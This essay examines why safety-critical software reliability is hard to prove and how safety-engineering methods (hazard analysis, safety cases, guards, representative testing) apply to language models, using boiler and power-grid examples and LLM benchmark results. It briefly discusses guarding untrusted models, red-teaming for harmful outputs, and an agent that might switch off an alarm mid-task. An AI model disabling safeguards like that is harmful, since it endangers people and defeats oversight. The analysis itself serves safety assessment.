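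Redundancy helps software much less than hardware, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Engineers have therefore tried having separate teams write different versions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how much the benefit depends on the versions failing independently. In their example, three versions run once per second and vote on the result, and each fails once in a million runs. The chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be anything from zero to about one in 100 if they don't.

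In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. Two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would allow. One reason, Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes on the same ones. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still finds clear evidence that using multiple versions brings some gain over a single version. But engineers cannot assume that the gain is as large as multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

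### What testing can prove

For the boiler, engineers could in principle show by testing alone that *p* is below 1/1,000. The chance that the system passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1/1,000, the chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row would be about 5%. So if the system passes all 3,000, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1/1,000.

If equipment in continuous use fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of no failures in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. After *T* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*T*. To show a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the threshold for SIL 4, engineers would need 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. Even if they split the hours among a thousand copies, each copy would have to run for about 34 years. The figures in an annex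 to IEC 61508 are ten times higher (30,000 demands for SIL 3 and three billion hours for SIL 4) because they are for the strictest end of each band.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reach the same conclusion for a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. With 10,000 copies on test, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a program has run for a certain time without failing, someone with no prior opinion should give it an even chance of running for as long again. A thousand hours without failure are therefore very weak evidence that a program will run for the next million without failing.

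Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't.

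The kind of test matters as much as the number. The 3,000 demands on the boiler's shutdown system have to resemble those it will face in service: a slow rise when the laundry stops using steam, a sudden surge, a cold start, a day when one sensor is already broken. Three thousand repeats of the same slow rise would prove very little. The real boiler produces only one demand in ten years, so the engineers would have to simulate most of them. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the system's responses are correct.

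Daniels and Tudor object to the statistics because the formulas assume that a program is equally likely to fail on every run. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then fail on 29 February 2020. A test record is weaker evidence of reliability when a program's behaviour depends more on earlier events. They concede that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock that stores nothing between runs. The boiler's computer comes close to that, since it mostly compares three readings with the number 12.

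### Evidence from the design

Because testing reaches its limits so early, engineers also need reasons from the design to believe that a system will work. In other branches of engineering, they can build in a margin, since a steel drum that holds at 20 bar will also hold at 15. Software has no such continuity. A program that handles the inputs 14 and 16 correctly can still fail on 15.

Engineers can keep the program small enough to check completely. If each of the three sensors can send 4,096 different values, the computer may receive about 69 billion combinations. Nobody will try them all on the real boiler, but a mathematical proof can show that the computer always sends the command to close when two readings are at or above 12 bar. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are feasible only if the designers have planned the system for them. A shutdown system's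 program can stay small because a few measurements are enough to tell whether the boiler is still in its safe range, without a model of how gas burns or steam flows.

Proofs also have limits. The person or program that writes one can make a mistake, and even a correct proof applies only to a description of the system, which may not match the installed boiler. If a technician fits a sensor with a different scale from the one in the description, the drum may burst even though the proof is correct.

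A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next project will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next product falls short is still one in twelve. This estimate may be optimistic, since it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

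Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation of the requirements, which checks whether meeting them would remove the danger. Suppose a boiler's gas supply is required to stop within two seconds. Engineers verify this by timing the valves, which close in 1.9 seconds. To validate the requirement, they simulate the burner at full power with the steam outlet blocked. The pressure rises by two bar a second and is close to 16 bar by the time the valves have closed. The boiler is still dangerous even though the system meets its requirement, so the requirement has to change.

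### The safety case and what follows it

All this evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The main claim in the boiler's safety case might be that the shutdown system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Smaller claims about the sensors, the computer, the valves and the staff would support it, each with its own evidence. The regulator or an independent assessor then decides whether the argument holds.

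Bloomfield and Rushby want the safety case to establish both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. An engineer might be 95% confident that *p* is below 1/1,000, which means expecting to be wrong about one such claim in twenty. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find that it is. In their version of the method, reviewers attach written doubts to any step, and the engineers must either refute each doubt or list it as a remaining risk. For the boiler, a reviewer might object that every simulated demand began with all three sensors working.

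The safety work continues after the hospital switches the boiler on. The calculation assumed that the shutdown system would have to act once in ten years. If it has to act three times in the first two years, the controller is much worse than the engineers thought, and a fatal accident is correspondingly more likely. Changes to the boiler can also make it less safe. A more powerful burner, for example, would raise the pressure faster, and the valves might then close too late. The builders of the Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4, and Daniels and Tudor cite the accident that followed as proof that even a small change in how a system operates can be catastrophic.

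### Where the methods have failed

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. According to Daniels and Tudor, the software met its requirements, but those requirements led it to apply full nose-down trim after a sensor failed. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a typical but egregious example of bad requirements, because nobody had properly addressed the likelihood and dangers of a single-sensor fault. Engineers routinely examine such faults in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The methods were available, but they depend on their users' judgement and on organisations acting on the findings.

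Requirements are the usual weak point in aviation. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw, partly because its software held back the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing-gear legs carried weight. By contrast, Daniels and Tudor know of no airliner lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B, or its successor DO-178C, failed to meet its requirements. When they wrote this, the standards had been in use for nearly 30 years and some 27,000 commercial jets were in service. The record is impressive, but it could accumulate only once the aircraft were flying, and it covers one industry's way of writing programs.

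Engineers still disagree about whether software can have a failure rate. IEC 61508 allows statistical evidence for software, while DO-178C does not let engineers treat a software level as a failure rate. MIL-STD-882E avoids the question by having engineers combine the severity of a possible mishap with the software's degree of control to determine how rigorously they must develop and test the software. According to the trade magazine Electronic Design, Littlewood observed in 1980 that programmers who were given a failure budget often objected that they were paid to write reliable programs.

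SILs have a related weakness when applied to software. IEC 61508 recommends stricter development practices at each higher level, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still did not agree on what following those practices proved about the finished system. A developer can follow every practice recommended for SIL 3 without showing that the program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Meanwhile, the protection system of a British reactor design needed a failure probability of no more than one in a billion, 100 times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier, although the ability to prove such reliability had not improved to the same degree.

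Littlewood and Strigini see only a few honest options when nobody can show that a system meets its limit. Its owner can leave it out of service, or use it and admit that confidence in it is limited. The limit can also be relaxed, at least for the first years of operation, but they consider that a political decision about acceptable risk. In their view, engineers should not disguise that decision by stretching the evidence.

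## What happens when a language model is put through these tests

OpenAI made an early attempt to apply safety engineers' methods to a language model, Codex. Codex was a GPT model trained further on public code from the website GitHub. It turned descriptions in ordinary language into programs, and programmers used it through OpenAI's interface or through an assistant called Copilot. OpenAI published some findings about its hazards in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues explained the method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022).

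### The Codex hazard analysis

Engineers usually know what a machine can do before they assess how it might hurt someone. Nobody knew what Codex could do, so the team tested its abilities first. The results were encouraging when a task involved two or three related variables, and poor when it involved four or more. Codex never produced a correct program for tasks that required coordinating several processes running at once. Some of its programs called functions that did not exist. A single word in the description often determined whether the program was correct.

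The team then looked for hazards from six sources: the model's applications, mismatches between its output and the user's intention, the design of the product, the law, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They rated each hazard for severity and probability, using a version of the matrix in the military standard MIL-STD-882E. The standard's definitions of severity left out much of the harm a language model can do to people, so the team added harms such as incitement, discrimination and "consequential error". A consequential error is a mistaken belief that leads a person or an institution into a damaging decision, which excludes trivial mistakes such as a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

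The team gave three sample entries:

| Hazard | First rating | Some of the proposed controls | Rating with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile groups use Codex to build weapons or other safety-critical systems | Catastrophic, improbable | Limits on the number of requests | Major, improbable |
| Codex adds further faults to code that already has some | Critical, probable | Tools that analyse the code, warnings about the model's limits | Critical, occasional |
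| Codex writes code that disadvantages certain groups of people | Critical, probable | Rules on use, blocked outputs, better training data | Critical, occasional |

Under the team's rules, a risk that is both critical and probable is unacceptable, and the operator must stop and fix it at once. The controls reduce the second and third risks, but only to a level where senior managers must decide whether to accept them.

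The team had too little data to base these ratings on measured failure rates, so they used their tests of Codex to choose each probability from the military standard's scale. They also called the effect of the controls an open question. The first entry shows how much the ratings depended on judgement. A limit on requests should lower the probability, because it would make it harder to build a weapon with Codex, but the team lowered the severity instead.

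That entry also became outdated quickly. Khlaaf and colleagues rated the hazard improbable because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks, and they warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced. Models now write far larger programs. When a rating depends on what a model cannot do, engineers have to repeat the analysis for every new model.

The team recommended that the documentation state whether anyone had certified the system for writing safety-critical programs, in which fields, and on what evidence. This anticipated the later debate about barring such models. The team also worried that programmers would stop checking the output, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel", and suggested marking generated code and adding delays so that people would read it.

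### Tying the analysis to one use

Khlaaf soon criticised her own framework in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), writing that its six hazard sources were too general to lead anyone systematically to the hazards of a particular use. She proposed starting with an operational design domain, which states the conditions a system is meant to operate in. Assessors do this for self-driving cars because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. She argued that without such stated conditions, a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risks.

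Khlaaf describes the conditions under five headings: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system where a problem arises or spreads, such as training data or a sensor), legally protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the combinations and record each hazard they find, with its trigger and effects. In one of her examples, a calculation in a self-driving vehicle produces an error code instead of a number. The code ends up in the speed-limit field, and the vehicle accelerates out of control.

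Suppose the hospital with the steam boiler gives its technicians a language model that reads the alarm log and the manual and suggests what to do (this example and its figures are invented). The application is now one boiler. The vectors include an outdated manual and a badly worded question. Since language is one of Khlaaf's protected characteristics, the assessors would check whether the advice gets worse when a technician types in Polish. One entry might describe a technician asking whether to restart the burner after it has tripped and gas has collected in the furnace. The model misses the relevant line in the log and recommends a restart, and the furnace explodes.

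Khlaaf also wants assessors to specify the role of the "human in the loop", such as correcting the model, bearing accountability, adding friction or being a "warm body". The technician is a safeguard only if he has the time and knowledge to reject bad advice.

She also distinguishes between doing what people want and being safe. AI developers often treat a model as safe if it follows human intentions, a property they call alignment. For a self-driving car, getting into the correct lane before a turn is an ordinary requirement, while not crossing a lane boundary when that would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply is a safety requirement. Likewise, a model that helps an impatient technician restart the boiler as fast as possible is aligned with his wishes but dangerous to everyone in the building.

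Like the Codex analysis, this method doesn't show how likely a hazard is. Khlaaf leaves that question to future research, because a learning system's design doesn't determine what it learns. Even so, a narrow domain makes the other tests much easier to attempt.

### Specification

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers face two separate difficulties. With any component that learns, engineers cannot describe in detail how it works, so they have trouble checking the design against the requirements. With a foundation model, they also have trouble writing the requirements, because its developer doesn't know where customers will use it.

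The second difficulty mostly disappears once the hospital has decided what the model will be used for. Its engineers can then write a proper safety requirement, such as that the system must never recommend a restart before someone has aired the furnace. This requirement applies to the hospital's system, not to the model. Other parts of the job are hard to specify. For example, nobody can list in advance every good explanation of an unusual alarm. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the same problem in most of the office work that people now give to language models, where users can recognise a correct result only when they see it.

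### Traceability

A language model fails the test in which engineers trace each requirement to the part of the system that fulfils it. An inspector can read the few lines of code in the boiler's shutdown computer that compare three pressure readings with the number 12. Nobody can point to the parameters in a language model that fulfil the rule about airing the furnace. Engineers can put the rule into the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each question, but a prompt only makes some answers more probable than others.

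Khlaaf would extend the tracing to the training data by recording where they came from and who processed them. These records could help to explain a fault, but they would not prove that the model always follows a rule. The hospital would do better to assign the rule to another component, such as an interlock that keeps the gas valves shut until a fan has aired the furnace for five minutes. An inspector can trace the requirement to the interlock, and the model's advice can no longer cause that explosion.

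### Predictable failure modes

Khlaaf considers failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) unsuitable for AI because it relies on knowing how a part can fail and roughly how often. The manufacturer of a gas valve, for example, knows roughly how often it sticks open and how often it sticks shut. Parts wear out at random, whereas software fails because of its design, and language models also behave unpredictably. Their failures can also be hard to see. One hazard on the Codex list was code that looked correct but did not do what the user had asked.

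Bloomfield and Rushby call everything a language model produces a hallucination, using the word more broadly than usual, because the model composes its answers instead of looking them up. Later training suppresses the harmful and useless hallucinations, but imperfectly, because there are "huge numbers of individually rare defects". If a program has one defect that causes an error every 5,000 years, the error will probably never appear. A program with a million such defects would go wrong about 200 times a year, and repairing a hundred of them would make no noticeable difference.

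Engineers can get around this by treating the model as an untrusted black box that may produce any output, including the worst possible one. They add a guard, a separate component that checks the output or limits its effects. If the boiler stays safe whatever the model recommends, they don't need a list of the model's failure modes. This approach works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A simple program can check that a restart sequence includes the airing step, but not that the model has correctly explained a strange noise in the feed pipe.

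### Independence of redundant copies

Three copies of a language model do not provide the same redundancy as three pressure sensors. If all three copies get the same question and always pick the most probable word, they will normally give the same answer, right or wrong. If they pick words with some randomness, a majority vote may correct an occasional error, but not a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

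The hospital could instead use models from three vendors and follow the majority. Suppose each gives dangerous advice on 5% of questions. If the errors were independent, at least two models would be wrong on only about 0.7% of questions. But all three use the same manual, and their training data probably overlap heavily. If a badly written page causes all three to give dangerous advice on 4% of questions, the majority is wrong at least 4% of the time, so adding two models lowers the error rate by at most one percentage point.

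Nobody can say how much such diversity helps, as with separately written versions of a program, so the hospital could not claim much credit for the extra models in its safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will have to use AI, provided that these are different from the model they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. The engineers would again need testing to show that the guards are more reliable.

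### Representative test data

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the general tests AI companies rely on give very little confidence in how a system will behave in use, because no established theory lets anyone infer that behaviour from what the testers measured.

The hospital can do better than a general benchmark. Its engineers could have experienced technicians write questions and correct answers based on old alarm logs, and keep them from the vendor so that they can't end up in the training data. The number of questions needed depends on what else protects the boiler. Suppose technicians ask the model 50 questions a year and catch nine out of ten dangerous answers before acting on them, and the hospital will let bad advice cause at most one extra demand on the shutdown system in 100 years. Then no more than one answer in 500 may be dangerous. If the model answered about 1,500 representative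 questions without giving a dangerous answer, the hospital could say with 95% confidence that it meets that limit.

A good model might well pass such a test, so a language model has the best chance of meeting a conventional standard when it only gives advice and a reliable shutdown system is in place. But the calculation depends on how many dangerous answers the technicians catch. If they come to trust the model and catch only half, the extra demands would come once in 20 years. The 1,500 questions also have to include the rare nights when several things go wrong together, and the old logs may contain few of those.

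### Control of changes

Test results apply only to the version that the engineers tested. Bloomfield and Rushby count configuration management, or keeping track of exactly which version of everything is in use, among the minimum conditions for trusting any system. A vendor that runs the model on its own computers can change the parameters, the filters or its hidden instructions to the model without changing the product's name. The hospital's 1,500 good answers would then no longer apply to the model it is using.

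The engineers could repeat the test after every update, but only if the vendor announces its updates. Repeating it takes little work once the questions are written. The engineers could also run a fixed copy of a model on the hospital's own computers. A fixed copy can pass this test about as well as any other program, but the hospital then has to decide when to install the vendor's corrections. The prompt, the temperature setting and the manual given to the model also need version control, since changing any of them can change the advice.

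Distributing updates is also risky. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when a faulty update to a security product disabled millions of computers around the world. If thousands of plants relied on one hosted model, a bad update could reach all of them on the same day.

### Measured and required reliability

Published error rates for language models, such as the 39% in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, are far above the limits in safety standards, such as one failure in 1,000 demands for SIL 3. The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because testers choose hard questions to distinguish good models from bad ones. A model given the right page of the manual also has an easier task than one answering from memory. An accuracy figure such as 50% therefore means little unless the reader knows which questions were asked.

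METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. In May 2026, METR put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50% chance of success, and at about three hours for an 80% chance. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. These are impressive results for an agent working alone, but an engineer cannot convert them into a failure rate per demand.

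One obstacle is that a demand is a specific event, such as the pressure reaching 12 bar, whereas METR averages over many different tasks. An 80% success rate could mean that the model fails every task one time in five, or that it always completes four-fifths of the tasks and never completes the rest. In the first case, the hospital could reduce failures by running the model several times and checking the results. In the second, repetition would be useless, but engineers might be able to identify the tasks the model fails and not give it those. Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two cases. A single run can be a poor guide to the next, as with the language model that gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.

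Safety standards also count dangerous failures, which METR's figures don't separate from other failures. An agent that stops halfway and asks for help has failed its task without hurting anyone, while another may finish the task but switch off an alarm along the way.

No one can safely extend the trend from 80% to the levels the standards require, either. A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve statisticians often use for success rates, drawn through 50% for 16-hour tasks and 80% for three-hour tasks reaches 99.9% for tasks that take a person about 14 seconds. That figure is an artefact of the chosen curve, since results for tasks lasting hours give almost no information about success rates so close to 100%. Even a measured rate of 80% on exactly the right task would fall short of SIL 1, the lowest grade, which requires at least 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that developers can't get from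 everyday reliability to critical reliability by trying harder with the same methods.

### The dispute over "safety case" and "red-teaming"

AI laboratories have adopted some of the vocabulary of safety engineering, and safety engineers dispute how they use it. A safety case traditionally argues that a system meets a limit already set. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by Khlaaf and Myers West, describes a "robustness target set based on a safety case", which reverses the order. The order matters because a company that derives the target from its own argument decides both how safe its product must be and whether it is safe enough.

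The term "red-teaming" comes from the military and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to test whether its staff can detect and stop it. In AI, the term usually means that testers try to get harmful outputs from a model, and the developer then adjusts the model. Khlaaf thinks this should be called "boundary testing" or "stress testing". Khlaaf and Myers West object to assessing safety in the abstract, and their objection also applies to this kind of testing, because the sentence "Restart the burner now" is harmless or deadly depending on what is in the furnace.

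The laboratories have a reasonable case for assessing models in general rather than separately for each site. OpenAI expected some of its published findings on Codex to apply to other code-writing systems, though it said they were not a full account of any product's safety features. No developer could write a separate safety case for every site that uses its model. Some dangers also come from what a model can do rather than from a fault in one installation. If a model can give competent help with a biological weapon, the engineers at a hospital that uses it can do nothing about that danger.

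This justifies the assessments but not necessarily the name "safety case", which may lead a buyer to assume that the model has met an engineering standard. Khlaaf and colleagues also changed established definitions when they added incitement and discrimination to the military's severity categories, but they printed the new definitions in full so that readers would not mistake them for the old ones. The laboratories could avoid much of the confusion by doing the same for "safety case".

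Bloomfield and Rushby, who fall between the two camps, favour structured safety arguments for AI but find that the AI community often uses them with too little scepticism. None of the company and government frameworks they examined in 2024 discussed guards or other protective components around the model. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. Engineers from the older tradition have also begun to use the phrase "AI safety cases". Stroud (2026) put them on the agenda alongside the assurance of nuclear systems in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, a talk for the safety consultancy Adelard.

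In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby ask engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They want developers to give customers access to safety evidence and a way to connect external checks. For the boiler, the vendor might supply test results, version numbers and notice of updates, while the hospital's engineers argue that the boiler is safe with the model attached. This division seems sensible because each side would vouch only for what it can know. It would also require vendors to disclose more than a product's name and a benchmark score.

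### Standards that allow for machine learning

Standards bodies have begun to address the gap between IEC 61508 and systems that learn. In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on functional safety and AI that sorts AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class, engineers can identify other methods to make up the shortfall for the second, and nobody knows of adequate methods for the third. TR 5469 also distinguishes AI that takes part in a safety function from AI that works alongside one. A language model that ran the boiler's shutdown function would presumably belong in the third class today, whereas a model that only gave advice and had no connection to the shutdown system would face much lighter requirements.

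TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements, and manufacturers cannot certify products against it. ISO and IEC planned a successor with requirements, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440.

UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires the developer to present a safety case for the whole vehicle, including any components that learn. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020 and released a third edition in 2023. The standard lists the topics that the case must cover but doesn't prescribe any particular technology. A similar standard for industrial plants could allow a language model without anyone having to trace a requirement to its parameters. But UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so under such a standard the hospital or its regulator would still have to decide whether to accept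 one dangerous answer in 500.

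## Allocating power on an electricity grid

Grid engineers had a partial standard for acceptable risk long before language models existed. The N-1 rule requires a grid to keep operating after the loss of any one element, such as a power line or a generator. The rule applies to the grid itself, so a plan has to pass the same calculation whether a language model or an engineer wrote it.

### What a control room decides

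A grid can store little electricity, so power plants have to produce almost exactly what customers use each second. When they produce too little, their generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. If it drops far enough, plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse and can cause a blackout.

Operators choose which plants will run hours or days in advance, a step called unit commitment, because a large plant can take hours to start. They then choose the cheapest combination of outputs from those plants that meets demand, which is called economic dispatch, and revise it every few minutes. They also keep some plants running below full output so spare capacity is available at once if another plant fails.

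Grid operators decide how much power each plant generates, which is called dispatch, but they have less control over which lines carry it. Power spreads across all the lines between a plant and its customers, and more of it flows through lines with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). Engineers use a power-flow calculation to find the flow on every line and the voltage at every bus, a junction where lines, plants or customers connect. Optimal power flow combines this calculation with dispatch to search for the cheapest plant outputs that keep every line and every voltage within its limits.

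If there isn't enough power for everyone, operators cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called load shedding. Deciding who loses power first is partly a question of values. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the policy institute RAND, warns that an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's overall performance.

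### The cheap dispatch and the secure one

Suppose a town uses 250 megawatts (MW). Generator A, some distance away, offers up to 300 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour. Generator B, next to the town, offers up to 200 MW at $50. Two identical circuits run side by side from A to the town, and each can carry 150 MW.

If A produces *a* megawatts and B produces the rest, the cost per hour is 20*a* + 50(250 − *a*), or 12,500 − 30*a* dollars. Each megawatt moved from B to A saves $30 an hour, so the cheapest dispatch is for A to produce all 250 MW, at $5,000 an hour. This also looks feasible on the network, because each circuit carries 125 MW.

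Then lightning strikes one of the circuits and disconnects it. The other circuit now carries all 250 MW, 67% more than its limit. The wire heats up and sags, and if nobody reduces the flow in time, protective relays disconnect that circuit too. The town would then lose power, because Generator B isn't running.

The grid can survive the loss of a circuit only if *a* is no more than 150. The cheapest secure dispatch is therefore A at 150 MW and B at 100 MW, which costs $8,000 an hour. Engineers call the calculation that includes these outages security-constrained optimal power flow.

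| Dispatch | Cost per hour | Flow on each circuit | Flow on the remaining circuit after an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 250 MW, B 0 MW | $5,000 | 125 MW | 250 MW, over the limit |
| A 150 MW, B 100 MW | $8,000 | 75 MW | 150 MW, at the limit |

The town pays an extra $3,000 an hour to guard against a failure that may not happen for years. Operators can sometimes avoid part of this cost, because a line can briefly carry slightly more power than its normal limit. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an experimental agent that assesses requests to connect new plants and allows lines to reach 110% of their normal limit after an outage. With that allowance, A could produce 165 MW and B 85 MW, for $7,550 an hour, as long as B could raise its output by 15 MW before the line overheated.

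Even the $8,000 dispatch doesn't fully satisfy the N-1 rule. If generator A failed, B could supply at most 200 MW, and the operators would have to cut off 50 MW of demand. No split between the two generators can fix this, so the town needs 50 MW of reserve from another source.

Suppose an operator asks a language model for the cheapest secure dispatch, and it answers, "Run generator A at 250 MW and keep generator B off. Each circuit then carries 125 MW, which leaves a margin of 25 MW, so the dispatch is N-1 secure at a cost of $5,000 an hour." Every number is right, and a busy reader who checks that 125 is less than 150 will find nothing wrong. But the 25 MW margin doesn't show that the dispatch is N-1 secure, because N-1 security depends on the margin after an outage.

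A conventional check catches the mistake because it does not use the explanation. The operator enters the two outputs into a contingency program, which removes each element in turn and recalculates the flows. The program calculates a flow of 250 MW on a line rated for 150 MW when either circuit is out, and a shortage of 50 MW when A is out.

The power-flow calculation also reveals errors that adding up capacities would miss. The two circuits' limits add up to 300 MW, but if one circuit had twice the impedance of the other, it would carry only a third of the power. The other would carry 167 MW, so the $5,000 dispatch would overload it even with both circuits in service.

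### Models that do the arithmetic themselves

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern of plausible figures and wrong physics in real models. They gave openly available models a description of a test grid with 14, 30 or 118 buses and asked for the optimal power flow. They tested each model on 1,000 cases per experiment, checking whether each generator and voltage stayed within its limits and whether the power flowing into each bus matched the power flowing out.

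The models kept generators and voltages within their limits at least 96% of the time, and usually 100%, but they balanced the power at no more than a quarter of the buses. On the 14-bus grid, one model with 32 billion parameters met every generator and voltage limit but balanced the power at only 0.4% of the buses. This is probably because the limits are printed in the question, so a model can pick a number between them, whereas the balance at each bus depends on its neighbours. For the same reason, a person reading the answer would probably check the limits first.

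Training the models further on solved examples made their answers tidier but hardly more feasible. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for meeting the constraints, the share of balanced buses on the 30-bus grid rose from 11% to 25%. With a line out of service, the share was 18%. The models were small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

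Some commercial models have trouble even with three buses. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (Chen, Huang and Sun, 2026) tested three models on a textbook method that starts with a guess at the voltages and corrects it repeatedly until it stops changing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when given a short question in ordinary prose, coming within 5% of the right answer in 54% of 50 cases and missing by more than 20% in 22% of them. When the prompt instead gave structured data, wrote out the procedure and asked the model to show each step, only 22% of its answers came within 5%. A second run with 100 new cases gave a similar best result.

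*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) is the most direct test of the N-1 kind of question. The three researchers wrote 200 questions about power systems by hand, in five groups of 40, and put them to ten models without tools. Two of the researchers graded every answer without knowing which model had produced it. The models answered 39% of the questions correctly overall. They did worst on questions about which lines, voltages or generators would exceed their limits, sometimes after an outage, and answered 22% of those correctly. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, answered 74% of all questions correctly and 63% of those about limits.

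One group of questions tested whether a model recognises that it lacks information. In one example, the model is told that the voltages at the two ends of a lossless line are 1.00 and 1.01, and is asked which way the power flows. The correct response is that the voltages alone don't determine the direction. The models responded correctly to 41% of the unanswerable questions in this group and 78% of the answerable ones. Unanswerable questions are a realistic danger in a control room, where a sensor may have failed without anyone noticing.

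Chowdhury and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose, and several of the ten models were small or old, so the 39% figure doesn't show how often models would err in a working control room. More capable models than GPT-5.4 have appeared since, and the gap between the best model and the rest suggests that these would do better, perhaps much better. But grid companies have had programs that solve these equations for decades, so there is little reason to let a language model do the arithmetic.

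### Models that use a solver

Most serious proposals therefore let the model choose what to calculate and leave the calculation to a conventional solver. In one example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent disconnects a line in a simulated grid, runs the power flow and finds that the voltage is too high at two buses. It lowers the settings of some generators, runs the power flow again and confirms that no violations remain. The same final check would have caught the $5,000 dispatch.

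Reliable data also help. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 28 of the 40 *PS-HalluBench* questions about which parts of a network are connected, and 39 when it was given a verified description of the network.

Access to a solver was a less complete fix in a separate experiment by the same researchers, in which GPT-5.4 had to find the best places for small generators on simulated local networks. It found the best arrangement in 20% of 40 cases on its own, and in 70% when it could try ten arrangements on a solver over five rounds. A rule of thumb that used the same solver succeeded in 55%, though it did much worse than the model when it missed. The rule took about 0.02 seconds per case, and the model took more than seven minutes. The researchers got the correct answers by having a program try every possible arrangement, of which there were never more than 2,278, so an engineer doesn't need a language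 model for problems of that size.

Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, tested four models on work closer to a control engineer's. They connected the models to a professional solver and a synthetic 200-bus grid based on Illinois. One task was to test the loss of single lines and rank the most critical. All four models found the most expensive outage, on the line to a nuclear plant, which would raise costs by 21.6%. Other outages are more serious because no dispatch can then keep the grid within its limits, and a blackout may follow. The grid had at least two such outages. All four models missed one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also missed the other.

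The solver made no mistake. The models never ran it on the missing line, probably because they stopped too early in a list of heavily loaded lines. They also put cost ahead of feasibility, which Konjicija and Peleš attribute to the instructions mentioning cost first. An experienced engineer would have known that a possible blackout matters more. A final check of the reported outages would not have found the error, because every reported outcome was correct.

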